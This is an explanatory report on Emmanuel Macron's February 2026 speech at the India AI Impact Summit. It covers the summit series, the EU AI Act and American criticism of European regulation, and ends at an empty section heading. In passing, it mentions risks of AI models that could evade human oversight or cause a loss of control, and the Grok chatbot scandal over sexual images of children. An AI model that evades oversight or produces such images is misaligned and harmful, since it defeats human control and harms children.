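# Macron's defence of European AI regulation at the India AI Impact Summit, February 2026

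## The summit, the dispute and the law behind it

In a speech at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron rejected American criticism of the European Union's rules on artificial intelligence. He also promised that France, which held the G7 presidency that year, would make protecting children from AI and "digital abuse" one of its priorities. His audience included Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who hosted the summit, along with other heads of government and the chiefs of several American companies that sell AI in Europe.

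Macron named no critics, referring only to "misinformed friends". A day earlier, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser, had told delegates at the summit that he would continue to "rant" against laws that hold back entrepreneurs, and had singled out the EU's AI Act, according to the Irish Examiner's *Macron defends EU AI rules and vows crackdown on child ‘digital abuse’*. At the previous summit a year earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had warned against "excessive regulation" of AI.

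### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The New Delhi meeting was the fourth in a series that began in England in November 2023. The series has no treaty or permanent secretariat. Each host picks the title and agenda, so the titles give a fair idea of what the host governments wanted.

Britain called its 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. Its purpose, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to find next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the day and any that might surpass them. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India and France, and the European Union agreed to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or from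 systems that don't behave as their makers intended, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to base their policies on it.

The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, was named only after the city. Leaders there put innovation and inclusivity beside safety and called the three "interrelated goals" (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The most detailed passages were still about safety. Ministers wanted to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, for instance because it could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. Fewer countries signed than at Bletchley. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration,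 and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement. India signed only the ministers' statement, and China signed neither.

France then hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The programme turned towards investment, practical uses, and AI's effects on jobs and the environment. Macron announced nearly €110 billion in private investment pledges for France. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" on safety.

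By the New Delhi summit, the word in the series' title had become "impact". India was the first host from the Global South, the usual name for the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and chose the theme "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Kapoor (2026), in *India AI summit*, described a series that had grown from a modest meeting on the safe use of AI into an "all-purpose jamboree trade fair". The Indian government's press office partly agreed, writing in *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (PIB, 2026), "This is not a trade fair alone."

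Observers disagree about when the summits' focus changed. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* places a "decisive shift" from hazards to benefits at New Delhi. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), some policymakers said the move from governance to commerce happened at Paris, and the earlier record mostly supports them. The change was also more in emphasis than in subject. The Bletchley signatories had already asked for "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, and New Delhi still had a working group on safe and trusted AI. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

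Macron was in an awkward position because he was defending regulation at a summit whose hosts had moved closer to his critics' emphasis on growth, a shift he had helped bring about. In Paris he had complained that Europe was "too slow" for investors and called on the EU to "simplify regulation".

### The New Delhi meeting and Macron's place in it

The event at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi, combined a diplomatic summit with a public exhibition. The summit had seven working groups, a plenary session for leaders on 19 February and a round table that evening at which company chiefs met heads of government. The exhibition covered more than 70,000 square metres, and PIB counted thirteen pavilions, twelve national and one shared by African countries. The organisers had planned to finish on 20 February but kept the exhibition open for one more day, so sources give two closing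 dates.

About 600,000 people attended in person, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, published by NeGD, the Indian government's agency for digital administration, but that number includes students and families who came to see the stands. The foreign ministry's count, in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnaw on AI Impact Summit 2026*, is a better measure of the summit itself: 20 world leaders, 45 ministerial-level delegations and 100 countries. Other tallies put the number of ministers at 60, which may still be consistent with that count because a delegation can include more than one minister.

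Besides Macron and Modi, the leaders included Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Spain's Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez and UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Amodei attended from the industry. Bill Gates and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, cancelled. Nolan reported that India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Governments closed the summit with a voluntary text, the New Delhi Declaration.

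Macron treated the New Delhi summit as the continuation of a joint project with India. The two countries had co-chaired the previous summit in Paris. Modi gave the opening address there at Macron's invitation and announced that India would host the next one, according to *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), published by the Embassy of India, Paris. In the transcript published as Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), Macron recalls the year "when France and India co-hosted" and speaks of what the two countries had achieved since. He spoke after Guterres and before Modi, at the end of a three-day official visit. During the visit, according to PMIndia, the Indian prime minister's website, the two leaders opened an India-France Year of Innovation in Mumbai and upgraded their countries' partnership.

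Macron had a second platform in the G7, whose presidency France held in 2026. The presidency rotates yearly among the members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the country holding it sets the group's agenda but cannot bind the others.

Neither role gave him power over the law he was defending. The AI Act is European Union law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes changes to it, and the European Parliament and the governments of the 27 member states have to agree on them. France is only one of those governments, though an outspoken one. Macron was therefore speaking in New Delhi as an advocate for Europe, and his promises about European rules depended on votes by the Parliament and the other governments.

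### The AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages from 2025. It covers companies that offer AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, which is a large part of why officials in Washington care about it.

The European Commission argues on its *AI Act* page that AI needs a special law because often nobody can find out why an AI system reached a decision. A person who loses a job or a public benefit may therefore be unable to show unfair treatment. Existing law gave some protection, but the Commission considered it inadequate. The EU regulates AI mainly by its use, so the same technique can be banned in one setting and face no special rule in another. The law sets four levels of risk and a separate set of duties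 for general-purpose AI models. The table gives the original timetable, which the EU partly changed in 2026.

| Category | Everyday example | Basic rule | Original start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Webcam software that reads employees' moods at work | No sale or use, with narrow exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk systems | A program that sorts CVs for a recruiter | Checks before sale, human oversight in use | 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices |
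| Transparency duties | A customer-service chatbot on a shop's website | Customers must know they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No specific duties | None |
| General-purpose AI models | The model behind a chatbot that drafts letters and writes code | Documentation and a copyright policy; safety duties for the most powerful | 2 August 2025 |

The original list had eight bans. Four cover harmful manipulation, the exploitation of weaknesses such as age or disability, social scoring, and predicting that an individual will commit a crime. Three more cover the indiscriminate scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the use of biometric data to infer traits such as religion. The last covers live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for cases such as a search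 for a missing person. In 2026 the EU added a ninth ban that deals with sexual images of real people, which none of the original eight covered.

High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban, and most of the complaints about cost concern them. A system can qualify as high-risk either because it is a safety component in a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a surgical robot, or because it serves a sensitive purpose on a list that includes exams, hiring, credit, policing and border control. The maker of a CV sorter, for example, must manage known risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and design the program so that a person can overrule it. Before selling the system, the maker must certify that it meets these requirements, and in most cases may do the assessment itself. An employer that uses the system must,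 among other duties, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it is in use. A program that does only a narrow preparatory task can fall outside the category, unless it profiles people.

The transparency duties are much lighter. In addition to the rule for chatbots, developers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect its origin, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. A labelled deepfake satisfies this part of the AI Act, though it may still break other laws.

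General-purpose AI models have no single use, so they fit badly into a law that sorts AI systems by use. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no separate chapter for them, and lawmakers added one after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations, its developer must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these rules, while national authorities enforce most of the others.

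Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. Under the original timetable, the Commission could not impose fines over general-purpose models until August 2026.

When Krishnan and Macron spoke in New Delhi, the bans and the duties on general-purpose models applied, but the rules for high-risk systems and the transparency duties did not yet. Neither man could point to experience with the most demanding part of the law, so Krishnan's charge that the law deters entrepreneurs and Macron's reply that "safe spaces win in the long run" were both largely forecasts.

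Much of what Macron said about children falls under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act. The Digital Services Act is the EU law on the duties of online platforms, including how they handle illegal content and protect minors. Both laws can apply to a single product. If a chatbot inside a social network produces an illegal image and users spread it there, the AI Act applies to the system that made the image and the Digital Services Act to the platform that carried it.

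## What Macron said on 19 February 2026

Macron spoke in English for about 17 minutes. He opened with "namaste" and a story about a street vendor, then spoke mostly about how countries can build AI, and closed with the Hindi cheer "Jai Ho!" His reply to critics of European regulation, which newspapers used for their headlines, was four short sentences long.

The machine-made transcript on Digital Watch needs some correcting. Many of its errors are only misspelt names, such as "MIPAL" for Mistral, the French AI company, but others change the meaning. In a passage on how Europe uses AI, the transcript shows Macron claiming "the only country in the world that has the capacity to do this". At the same point, Sonali (2026), in *'From no bank account to same vendor accepting online payments'*, reports him describing AI that transforms logistics and reinvents healthcare administration. A later garbled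 passage about "bridging racism" seems to be an appeal against digital fragmentation, which Lokmat Times led with in *Macron calls for inclusive global AI push at India AI Impact summit* (2026).

Macron did not number his points, but his argument runs roughly like this:

1. The world told India that it could not bring 1.4 billion people into the digital economy, and India did it.
2. AI has become a contest between great powers and very large companies, but nobody's dominance is inevitable.
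3. India and Europe already have models, computing power and skilled people of their own, so other countries can compete too.
4. Europe is building its AI industry while protecting its citizens, and safe places win in the long run.
5. No country has to be just a market for foreign AI, and no child should meet online what the law forbids elsewhere.
6. France and allies such as India should therefore build AI together and go on shaping its rules.

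He backed the early steps with numbers and examples. The fourth, on which his defence of European rules depends, he mostly asserted.

### The street vendor and the great powers

Macron said that ten years ago a street vendor in Mumbai could not open a bank account because the vendor had no address or papers, and that today the same vendor takes instant, free payments by phone. He credited three public systems: a digital identity for 1.4 billion people, a payment system that handles 20 billion transactions a month, and 500 million digital health IDs. All three are part of what Indians call the India Stack. Republic World's *From Mumbai’s Streets to Global AI* (2026) identified the payment system as UPI, which lets people send money between bank accounts with a phone app.

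The health figure was, if anything, too low, since India's health ministry counted more than 700 million health IDs during 2025. Macron's story about the vendor slightly simplifies the history. UPI started in 2016, but the Indian government began a mass campaign in August 2014 to open basic bank accounts, so by early 2016 a vendor without papers already had a better chance of getting an account than Macron suggested.

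The story is good evidence that a government outside the United States and China can build technology on a huge scale. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the speech. Identity and payment systems don't need the computing power that makes the largest AI models expensive, so India's success with those systems does not show that it can afford such models. The story also provides little evidence about European regulation, because India built something for companies to use, whereas a law like the AI Act puts duties on them.

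Macron then recalled that over the past year the United States had announced Stargate, a plan for very large AI data centres, and China had launched DeepSeek, a family of AI models. "Big tech got even bigger," he said, and pointed out that much of it was in the room. The Statesman's *'AI for geopolitics'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "AI, GPU, chips are now directly translated in geopolitical and macroeconomic terms". The transcript has "chip extensions", which means chips. GPUs are the processors on which companies train and run most AI models.

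Macron answered that "hegemony from any quarter is not a fatality". The phrase is a literal translation of a French expression, not one of the machine's errors, and means that domination by any power, American or Chinese, is not inevitable. Two days earlier in Mumbai, according to DW (2026), he had said that neither France nor India wanted to "be subjected to any form of hegemony". He used DeepSeek only as a sign of rivalry, though it would have helped his case as the best-known example of a competitive model from a developer with far less money than the leading American companies.

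### Models, infrastructure, talent, capital and adoption

To show that there was a third way, Macron went through what he saw as the ingredients of an AI industry.

Macron began by comparing the AI models India and Europe had chosen. He said India had made a "deliberate sovereign choice" of small language models, which do specific tasks and can run on a smartphone, and had offered start-ups 38,000 GPUs at low rates. Europe had backed large models, he said, citing Mistral. He said both were right: "India chose granular and smart, and Europe chose sovereign and scaled."

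Macron valued Mistral at €12 billion, a fair rounding of the €11.7 billion valuation from its September 2025 funding round, which was led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. He was less accurate about its age, saying it was founded a little over two years earlier when it was closer to three. According to the machine-generated transcript, he also said Mistral had "over a million major clients". That is hardly believable for a company whose named customers are large corporations, and the same sentence of the transcript garbles the names of ASML and what is probably the shipping company CMA CGM. Digital Watch's summary nevertheless repeats the number as evidence.

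Macron's idea of independence allowed for the use of American models. He spoke of cooperation with them on the basis of "mutual respect and independence". The day before, at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in New Delhi, he had said that India and France wanted the computing capacity and talent to build "our own trusted AI systems", according to ThePrint's *AI development should serve humanity without overdependence on few global powers*. Open Magazine (2026) reported the aim as not being "totally dependent" on American and Chinese models, which is a more modest and achievable aim than the word "sovereign" suggests.

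On **infrastructure**, the transcript has Macron recalling "$109 billion" in AI investments announced in Paris, though those pledges were in euros. He then said France was delivering them with "a lot of data centers, 58 billion in 2025". He gave no currency for the second figure, presumably meaning euros again, and the sentence has no verb to show whether companies had spent the money, started projects worth that much, or merely confirmed their plans. These are very different stages for data centres, which take years to build, so the speech alone is not enough to check the progress he claimed.

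Macron's point about energy was stronger. He said France had exported 90 terawatt-hours of low-carbon electricity the previous year and that its nuclear plants could supply power when needed. Data centres use a lot of electricity, so a country with a surplus has an advantage in attracting them. He also mentioned Alice Recoque, a supercomputer that France will share with the Netherlands and Greece.

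Macron's figures on talent were hard to interpret. He said that India trains hundreds of thousands of AI engineers every year and has the world's second-largest developer community, with 500,000 engineers. If the 500,000 are AI engineers, India would have trained most of them in the past two or three years. If they are all software developers, the number is far too low, because India has millions. He also said France was doubling the number of AI scientists and engineers it trains, but gave no starting figure or date.

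Macron said France had more than 1,100 AI start-ups, which were creating tens of thousands of jobs. He named a few, including Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used website for sharing AI models. Its founders are French, but they started the company in New York and it still has its headquarters there, so it is a poor example of European independence, though a good one of French talent. He also said France was backing four technologies through four companies in quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations. The transcript lists five companies because the automatic transcription split Alice & Bob into two.

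He concluded that the smartest AI need not cost the most, and that skilled people and "the right purpose" matter more than money. He did not compare models to support this, and whether it is true depends on what the AI is for. A cheap model that answers farmers in their own dialect may well be more useful to them than a frontier model. But on tasks at the limit of what AI can do, the companies that spend the most on computing have generally been ahead.

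Macron listed capital but moved on to adoption without discussing it. He called India's approach "truly revolutionary" and cited services for 200 million farmers, travel advice for 400 million pilgrims and AI diagnosis for rural clinics, all on public digital systems at almost no cost. He did not say how many of those farmers and pilgrims use the services, and that number could be far lower than the number with access.

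Near the end of the speech, Macron returned to capital, citing a partnership that India and the United Arab Emirates had announced the week before. India would provide engineers and "frugal models", and the Gulf would provide money and infrastructure. He said France had a similar arrangement, with billions of euros from the Emirates for data centres and innovation. "This is not dependency," he said. "This is intelligent convergence." He did not explain why relying on foreign investors should worry France less than relying on foreign models. One possible reason is that a data centre stays in France and under French law whoever paid for it, while a foreign company can change or withdraw access to its model. However, an investor can still decline to fund another data centre.

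All this shows that India and Europe have AI industries worth taking seriously, but not that they can keep up with the leaders. Macron quoted the view that a country needs $400 billion "to be in the race", and his figures for Europe were well short of that. Masciaga, in *Macron*, reported that he was speaking "in the absence of continental champions" to rival the American and Chinese giants. Macron replied with a different measure of success, saying that the "money race" matters but that results for the population matter more.

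### The reply to "misinformed friends"

Macron defended European rules straight after the passage on adoption. He said Europe was using AI to run its energy grids and health services, and was proving that it could build a competitive industry "while protecting your citizens' data". He answered the critics by saying that Europe was "not blindly focused on regulation" but was a place to innovate and invest.

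He added that it was also "a safe space", and that "safe spaces win in the long run. I'm sure of that." Some accounts reported this as "safe haven", which sounds more like a promise to investors. The transcript, Sonali's report and the AFP news agency's story in Free Malaysia Today (*Macron tells AI summit he’s determined to ‘shape rules’ with allies*) all have "safe space".

Macron did not mention the AI Act. Digital Watch's *Macron calls Europe safe space for AI* reported that he "pointed to the EU AI Act" as evidence that Europe could regulate and still grow, but the transcript Digital Watch itself published contains no such remark. Most likely, a writer mistook background information for part of the speech. AFP's story includes a sentence about the law just before his quotation, but that sentence is clearly the agency's own explanation. The Irish Examiner's headline, that he defended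 "EU AI rules", is a reasonable interpretation, given Krishnan's attack on the law the day before. Still, Macron praised no particular provision and did not promise to keep any, so he could later support changes to the law without contradicting himself.

Macron most needed to support his claim that safe spaces win, but he added only that he was sure of it. Digital Watch, whose report wrongly said he had mentioned the AI Act, was right to complain that there was "not much evidence to back it up". Supporters could argue that customers may be more willing to buy AI they trust, that a single law for 27 countries can be simpler for companies than 27 different ones, and that safety rules may prevent the sort of disaster that turns the public against a technology. Critics would answer that a company has to survive the short run first, and that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, which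 have fewer customers to spread them over. The speech gives no evidence about which effect is larger. Europe's use of AI in energy grids shows that its rules have not stopped AI from being useful there, but not whether Europe would have had more or less of it under different rules.

### India, children and "the rules of the game"

Macron then turned from Europe to joint French-Indian projects, including an institute for AI in health and a tool for translating Indian languages. The transcript's "EMS Delhi" is AIIMS. Sorbonne University, one of the health institute's partners, confirmed that he had opened the institute there the day before. The university's press release wrongly describes him as co-host of the New Delhi summit.

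He also wanted AI to be open to poorer countries, and announced that it would be a main theme of a summit he would hold with Kenya in Nairobi in May. He said that France would use its G7 presidency to promote this vision, and that India would do the same as chair of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. He said that no country had to be just a market for foreign models and a source of personal data for the companies behind them. This was his sharpest remark about the American companies in the room, though he named none of them and it applies equally to Chinese ones.

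Macron turned next to child protection, which he called "one of our G7 priorities", and said that children should not find online what is "legally forbidden in the real world". He said France was therefore starting a process to ban social networks for under-15s, and he invited other countries to join a "coalition of willings". Reports tended to conflate the G7 priority with the ban. Bloomberg's headline, *Macron Says Social Media Curbs for Youth Will Be G-7 Priority* (2026), presented the curbs themselves as the priority, and Masciaga wrote much the same about the ban. Macron's promise for the G7 was broader and vaguer. He promised protection "against AI and digital abuse", which he did not define, while the ban was a French project that other countries could copy. He did not mention Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company that had caused a scandal over sexual images of children, although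 the Irish Examiner reported his remarks in the context of that scandal.

He also told Modi, "you will join this club," and called this great news. A few minutes later, Modi said that AI should be "child safe and family-guided", which falls short of agreeing to an age limit.

"Protecting our children is not regulation as well. It is civilization," Macron said. A law that makes companies turn away users under 15 is regulation in any ordinary sense. Calling it civilisation is effective rhetoric, since few people want to argue against civilisation, but it does not settle practical questions such as how platforms should determine a user's age.

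In his closing passage Macron promised that "we" would continue to shape "the rules of the game", together with allies such as India. He based the alliance on shared values, including science, the rule of law and "efficient multilateralism". Digital Watch took "we" to mean the European Union, but he had just been speaking about France, so the meaning is unclear. He did not say which rules he had in mind, or where governments would write them. When he listed what should happen next, "appropriate rules to prevent abuse" came third, after practical projects and funding and before partnerships. His claims about India's and Europe's technology, even if true, do not show that the two want the same rules. Both could want to avoid depending on American companies and still disagree about how strictly to regulate their own.

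### The remark about free speech

Macron made his bluntest remark of the week on 18 February at AIIMS, the medical institute, rather than in his summit speech. Bloomberg's *Macron Says Social Media’s Free Speech Arguments Are ‘Bullshit’* (2026) reported that he had called the free speech defence of social media platforms "pure bullshit". It presented the remark as a challenge to one of President Donald Trump's main foreign policy aims.

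In the fuller quotation in Fox News, Macron said free speech is bullshit "if nobody knows how you are guided" through it, and above all if the guide leads "from one hateful speech to another". He was talking about the algorithms that choose what each user sees. He argued that they all have biases, and that the consequences for democracy could be serious because nobody outside the companies knows how the algorithms are made or tested. He wanted the companies to disclose how they work, but said "We don't ask for regulation" and did not want the companies' intellectual property.

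Some headlines left the condition out. Washington Examiner's *Macron calls free speech ‘pure bulls***’ while blasting tech company executives*, for example, makes him sound as if he rejected free speech altogether. The next day, on the sidelines of the summit, he complained that people were "just quoting a small part" of what he had said, according to Lokmat Times' *Free speech should be based on respect, transparency* (2026). He insisted that he did believe in free speech, but said it meant "I will listen to you, and you will listen to me", according to IANS's *French President Macron blasts critics, calls for equal, reciprocal free speech* (2026). He described the use of opaque algorithms to spread racist speech as "a jungle".

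Macron's complaint was justified, but his critics had grounds beyond the clipped quotation. At AIIMS he had also said that he wanted "public order" and "to avoid racist speech, hateful speech". Transparency alone would not achieve that, because a platform could publish its entire algorithm and still recommend hateful posts. A government that wanted those posts gone would have to make the platform remove or demote them. This is the demand that American critics of European platform rules call censorship, and Macron did not withdraw it in his clarification on 19 February.

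## The American criticism of European AI rules

The American critics Macron called "misinformed friends" had been making their case for a year before he answered them. They attacked three European laws, only one of which is specifically about AI, and often mixed arguments that need quite different evidence. Some of the criticism is well founded, and European leaders had conceded parts of it before Macron spoke.

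### From Paris to New Delhi

In *Remarks*, delivered at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He promised that American AI would stay the "gold standard", free of ideological bias and good for workers, and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

Neither of Vance's two European examples was an AI law. He said the Digital Services Act forced American companies to take down content and police "so-called misinformation", and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, buried smaller firms in legal costs. Duball, in *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit*, pointed out that Vance never mentioned the AI Act. There was little to say about it yet because its first bans had applied for only nine days.

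By early 2026 the AI Act had become the main target of American criticism. In January, shortly before the World Economic Forum in Davos, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, called it "an absolute disaster". On 18 February, Krishnan promised to keep up his "rant". According to the Revolving Door Project, an American group that scrutinises government appointees, Krishnan helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan and its order to challenge AI laws passed by American states. He left his post in June 2026 but stayed on as an outside adviser.

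Kratsios delivered the best-known American line of the week, "We totally reject global governance of AI", on 20 February (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Macron had spoken the day before, so he could not answer it in his speech. The full text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), is the most complete statement of the American position. It names neither the EU nor the AI Act, but delegates almost certainly understood that Kratsios meant the EU when he warned against giving up the capacity to innovate "for the self-satisfaction of technocrats". He also had a commercial motive, since he used the speech to promote the American AI stack to other governments.

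Some people at the New Delhi summit were receptive to the criticism. *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), by Firefox maker Mozilla, reported that regulation had become "a faux pas" there and that people were promoting the AI Act "quite expertly as a cautionary tale".

### Start-ups and the cost of compliance

The simplest argument is that rules cost small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones. Vance said that the GDPR left smaller firms to choose between "endless legal compliance costs" and the risk of huge fines, and that some had blocked European users instead.

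He had chosen a good example. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and concluded that the GDPR had driven out about a third of them. New app launches fell by half. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the greater loss was probably the new apps that were never launched, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. The study did not measure any gains in privacy.

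The comparison with the GDPR probably exaggerates the AI Act's effect, because the GDPR covers almost any business that holds personal data, while most of the AI Act's costs fall on high-risk systems. A start-up that makes a spam filter or a writing assistant has light duties or none. The AI Act also gives small companies simpler paperwork, lower maximum fines and priority access to "sandboxes", where they can test a product under a regulator's supervision.

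For a start-up that does make a high-risk system, such as a CV sorter, the worry is real. The AI Act requires it to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. Renda and colleagues, in a 2021 cost study for the Commission, estimated that setting one up would cost a company between €193,000 and €330,000. A medical device maker that already has such a system would pay much less. The full amount could keep a company with five employees and one product from starting in Europe. These are forecasts, however, and when Krishnan spoke no one had yet counted the start-ups that the rules deterred.

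European defenders of the law often answer a different complaint. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that the companies facing the AI Act's safety tests can afford them because they "are not garage startups" but some of the richest corporations in history. That is a fair reply to Google or Meta, whose models the commentary discusses, but not to the maker of the CV sorter.

### Incumbents and speculative risks

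Kratsios and Vance also claimed that safety rules protect the companies that already lead the market. Kratsios said that a focus on "speculative risks" shuts developing countries out of the AI economy and "entrenches incumbents". In Paris, Vance had told governments to be suspicious when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, and to ask whether it would benefit the public or the company.

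A start-up that can afford to comply with a law might still lose customers who think a well-known supplier is legally safer. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found a similar pattern after the GDPR took effect. Within a week, websites had cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used for European visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

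Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the New Delhi summit that the world urgently needed "regulation or safeguards", the Irish Examiner reported, and proposed an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy. His request may be sincere, but it is also the sort Vance had warned about.

In February 2025, two other incumbents, Meta and Google, publicly attacked the draft code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act, according to GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. Meta's Joel Kaplan called its requirements "unworkable and technically infeasible", and Google's Kent Walker called the code a "step in the wrong direction". Companies that expected the rules to protect them would have had little reason to fight them. This isn't conclusive, since a company may oppose a rule that hurts it even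 if the rule hurts its rivals more. But the companies' criticism makes it harder for the American administration to argue that European rules benefit American technology giants while also arguing that the rules attack them.

The design of the AI Act also counts against the argument. Its safety duties for general-purpose models apply only above a very high level of computing power, so they exempt most small developers and fall most heavily on the incumbents. A challenger such as Mistral would reach the threshold only by training a model on a similar scale, but it would have to do that to catch up.

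The word "speculative" was already contestable in 2025. The Fortune commentary lists the risks as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It notes that leading AI companies had promised, at the Bletchley and Seoul summits and in voluntary commitments to the previous White House, to test for them. A company that has made that promise can object to the paperwork or the choice of tester, but an objection to testing itself is not very credible. By September 2026 the Trump administration was also reviewing some advanced models before release.

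### Talent and capital

A more general fear is that founders and investors will go elsewhere. Vance warned that the new industrial revolution would not come if "overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary". The investment gap is certainly large. Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone. The EU's main response, the InvestAI initiative, targeted €200 billion over several years, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.

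European economists share the fear. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, reported to the Commission in 2024 that almost 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of over $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, warned that Europe's most promising AI start-ups might move abroad or be bought by foreigners.

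Neither source shows that the AI Act is to blame. The departures Draghi counted happened before the law existed. He criticised European regulation, but also a shortage of venture capital and a market still split along national lines. The Carnegie Endowment's top recommendation was more investment, followed by digital infrastructure. On regulation, it asked for greater clarity rather than fewer rules, particularly about AI with both civilian and military uses.

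Britain offers a rough test, because it left the EU before the AI Act and has no equivalent law. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, but it attracted 24 times as much investment. So a country outside the AI Act can still fall far behind. The comparison is weaker evidence about the GDPR, which Britain largely kept.

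European leaders both defended their rules and made concessions. At the Paris summit, shortly after Vance's attack, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe", but added, "we have to cut red tape and we will", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Macron was blunter there, saying that Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world", as quoted by Duball.

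The Commission also dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. GZERO Media suggested that pressure from Washington and Silicon Valley might be having an effect. Vance's speech can't have been the cause, because the work programme announcing the withdrawal is dated the same day. But companies had been lobbying against the proposal for much longer.

Another European reply is that investors value predictability more than light rules. Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs, argued this in San Francisco in April 2026. Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) summarised the pitch as a regulatory environment that may be more restrictive but is stable and the same in every member state. This is a better argument than Macron's because it gives a reason why a company might prefer Europe. Three months later, however, the EU amended the AI Act. The changes delayed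 some of the costs that worried small companies, but made it harder to promise investors that the rules would not change.

### Local rules, sector by sector

Kratsios said that governments should regulate AI by use and by sector, with "smart updates" to existing law. He also said that governance "must be local", because it should serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people". He had put the same view to Fox News, calling for "smart, sector-specific regulations tailored to each nation's priorities".

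There is a good case for letting existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields. A medical regulator knows more about faulty diagnoses than a general AI authority does, and medical companies already know the regulator. Kratsios argued that industry can invest with confidence if tomorrow's rules are "common-sense developments of today's".

The AI Act is closer to this model than American critics imply. It mostly regulates uses of AI, and for products such as medical devices it builds on existing safety law. Unlike Kratsios's proposal, it sets common requirements for hiring, credit, policing and other areas in a single law. The Commission argues for this because the same problem, a decision nobody can explain, occurs in all of them. The sectoral approach has most trouble with general-purpose models, because a chatbot that both drafts contracts and discusses symptoms does not fit into any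 one sector.

"Local" is harder to define. Taken literally, it supports the EU, whose law comes from its own elected Parliament and member governments and applies in its own market. Kratsios's objection to *global* governance does not apply to that law, except that companies elsewhere have to follow it if they want European customers. Vance's position in Paris had the same difficulty. He invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations", then said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening restrictions on its technology companies. These statements conflict because a country free to choose its own rules must be free to choose ones that American companies dislike.

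The administration also wanted to limit state regulation of AI within the United States. A month before the summit, Kratsios asked Congress for a federal AI standard to replace a patchwork of state rules (McKenzie, 2026, *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*). By then, the Department of Justice had set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. A single standard is sensible enough, since a start-up would struggle to follow 50 different laws, and this is also one of the EU's main reasons for having a single AI Act for 27 countries.

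### Trust and child protection

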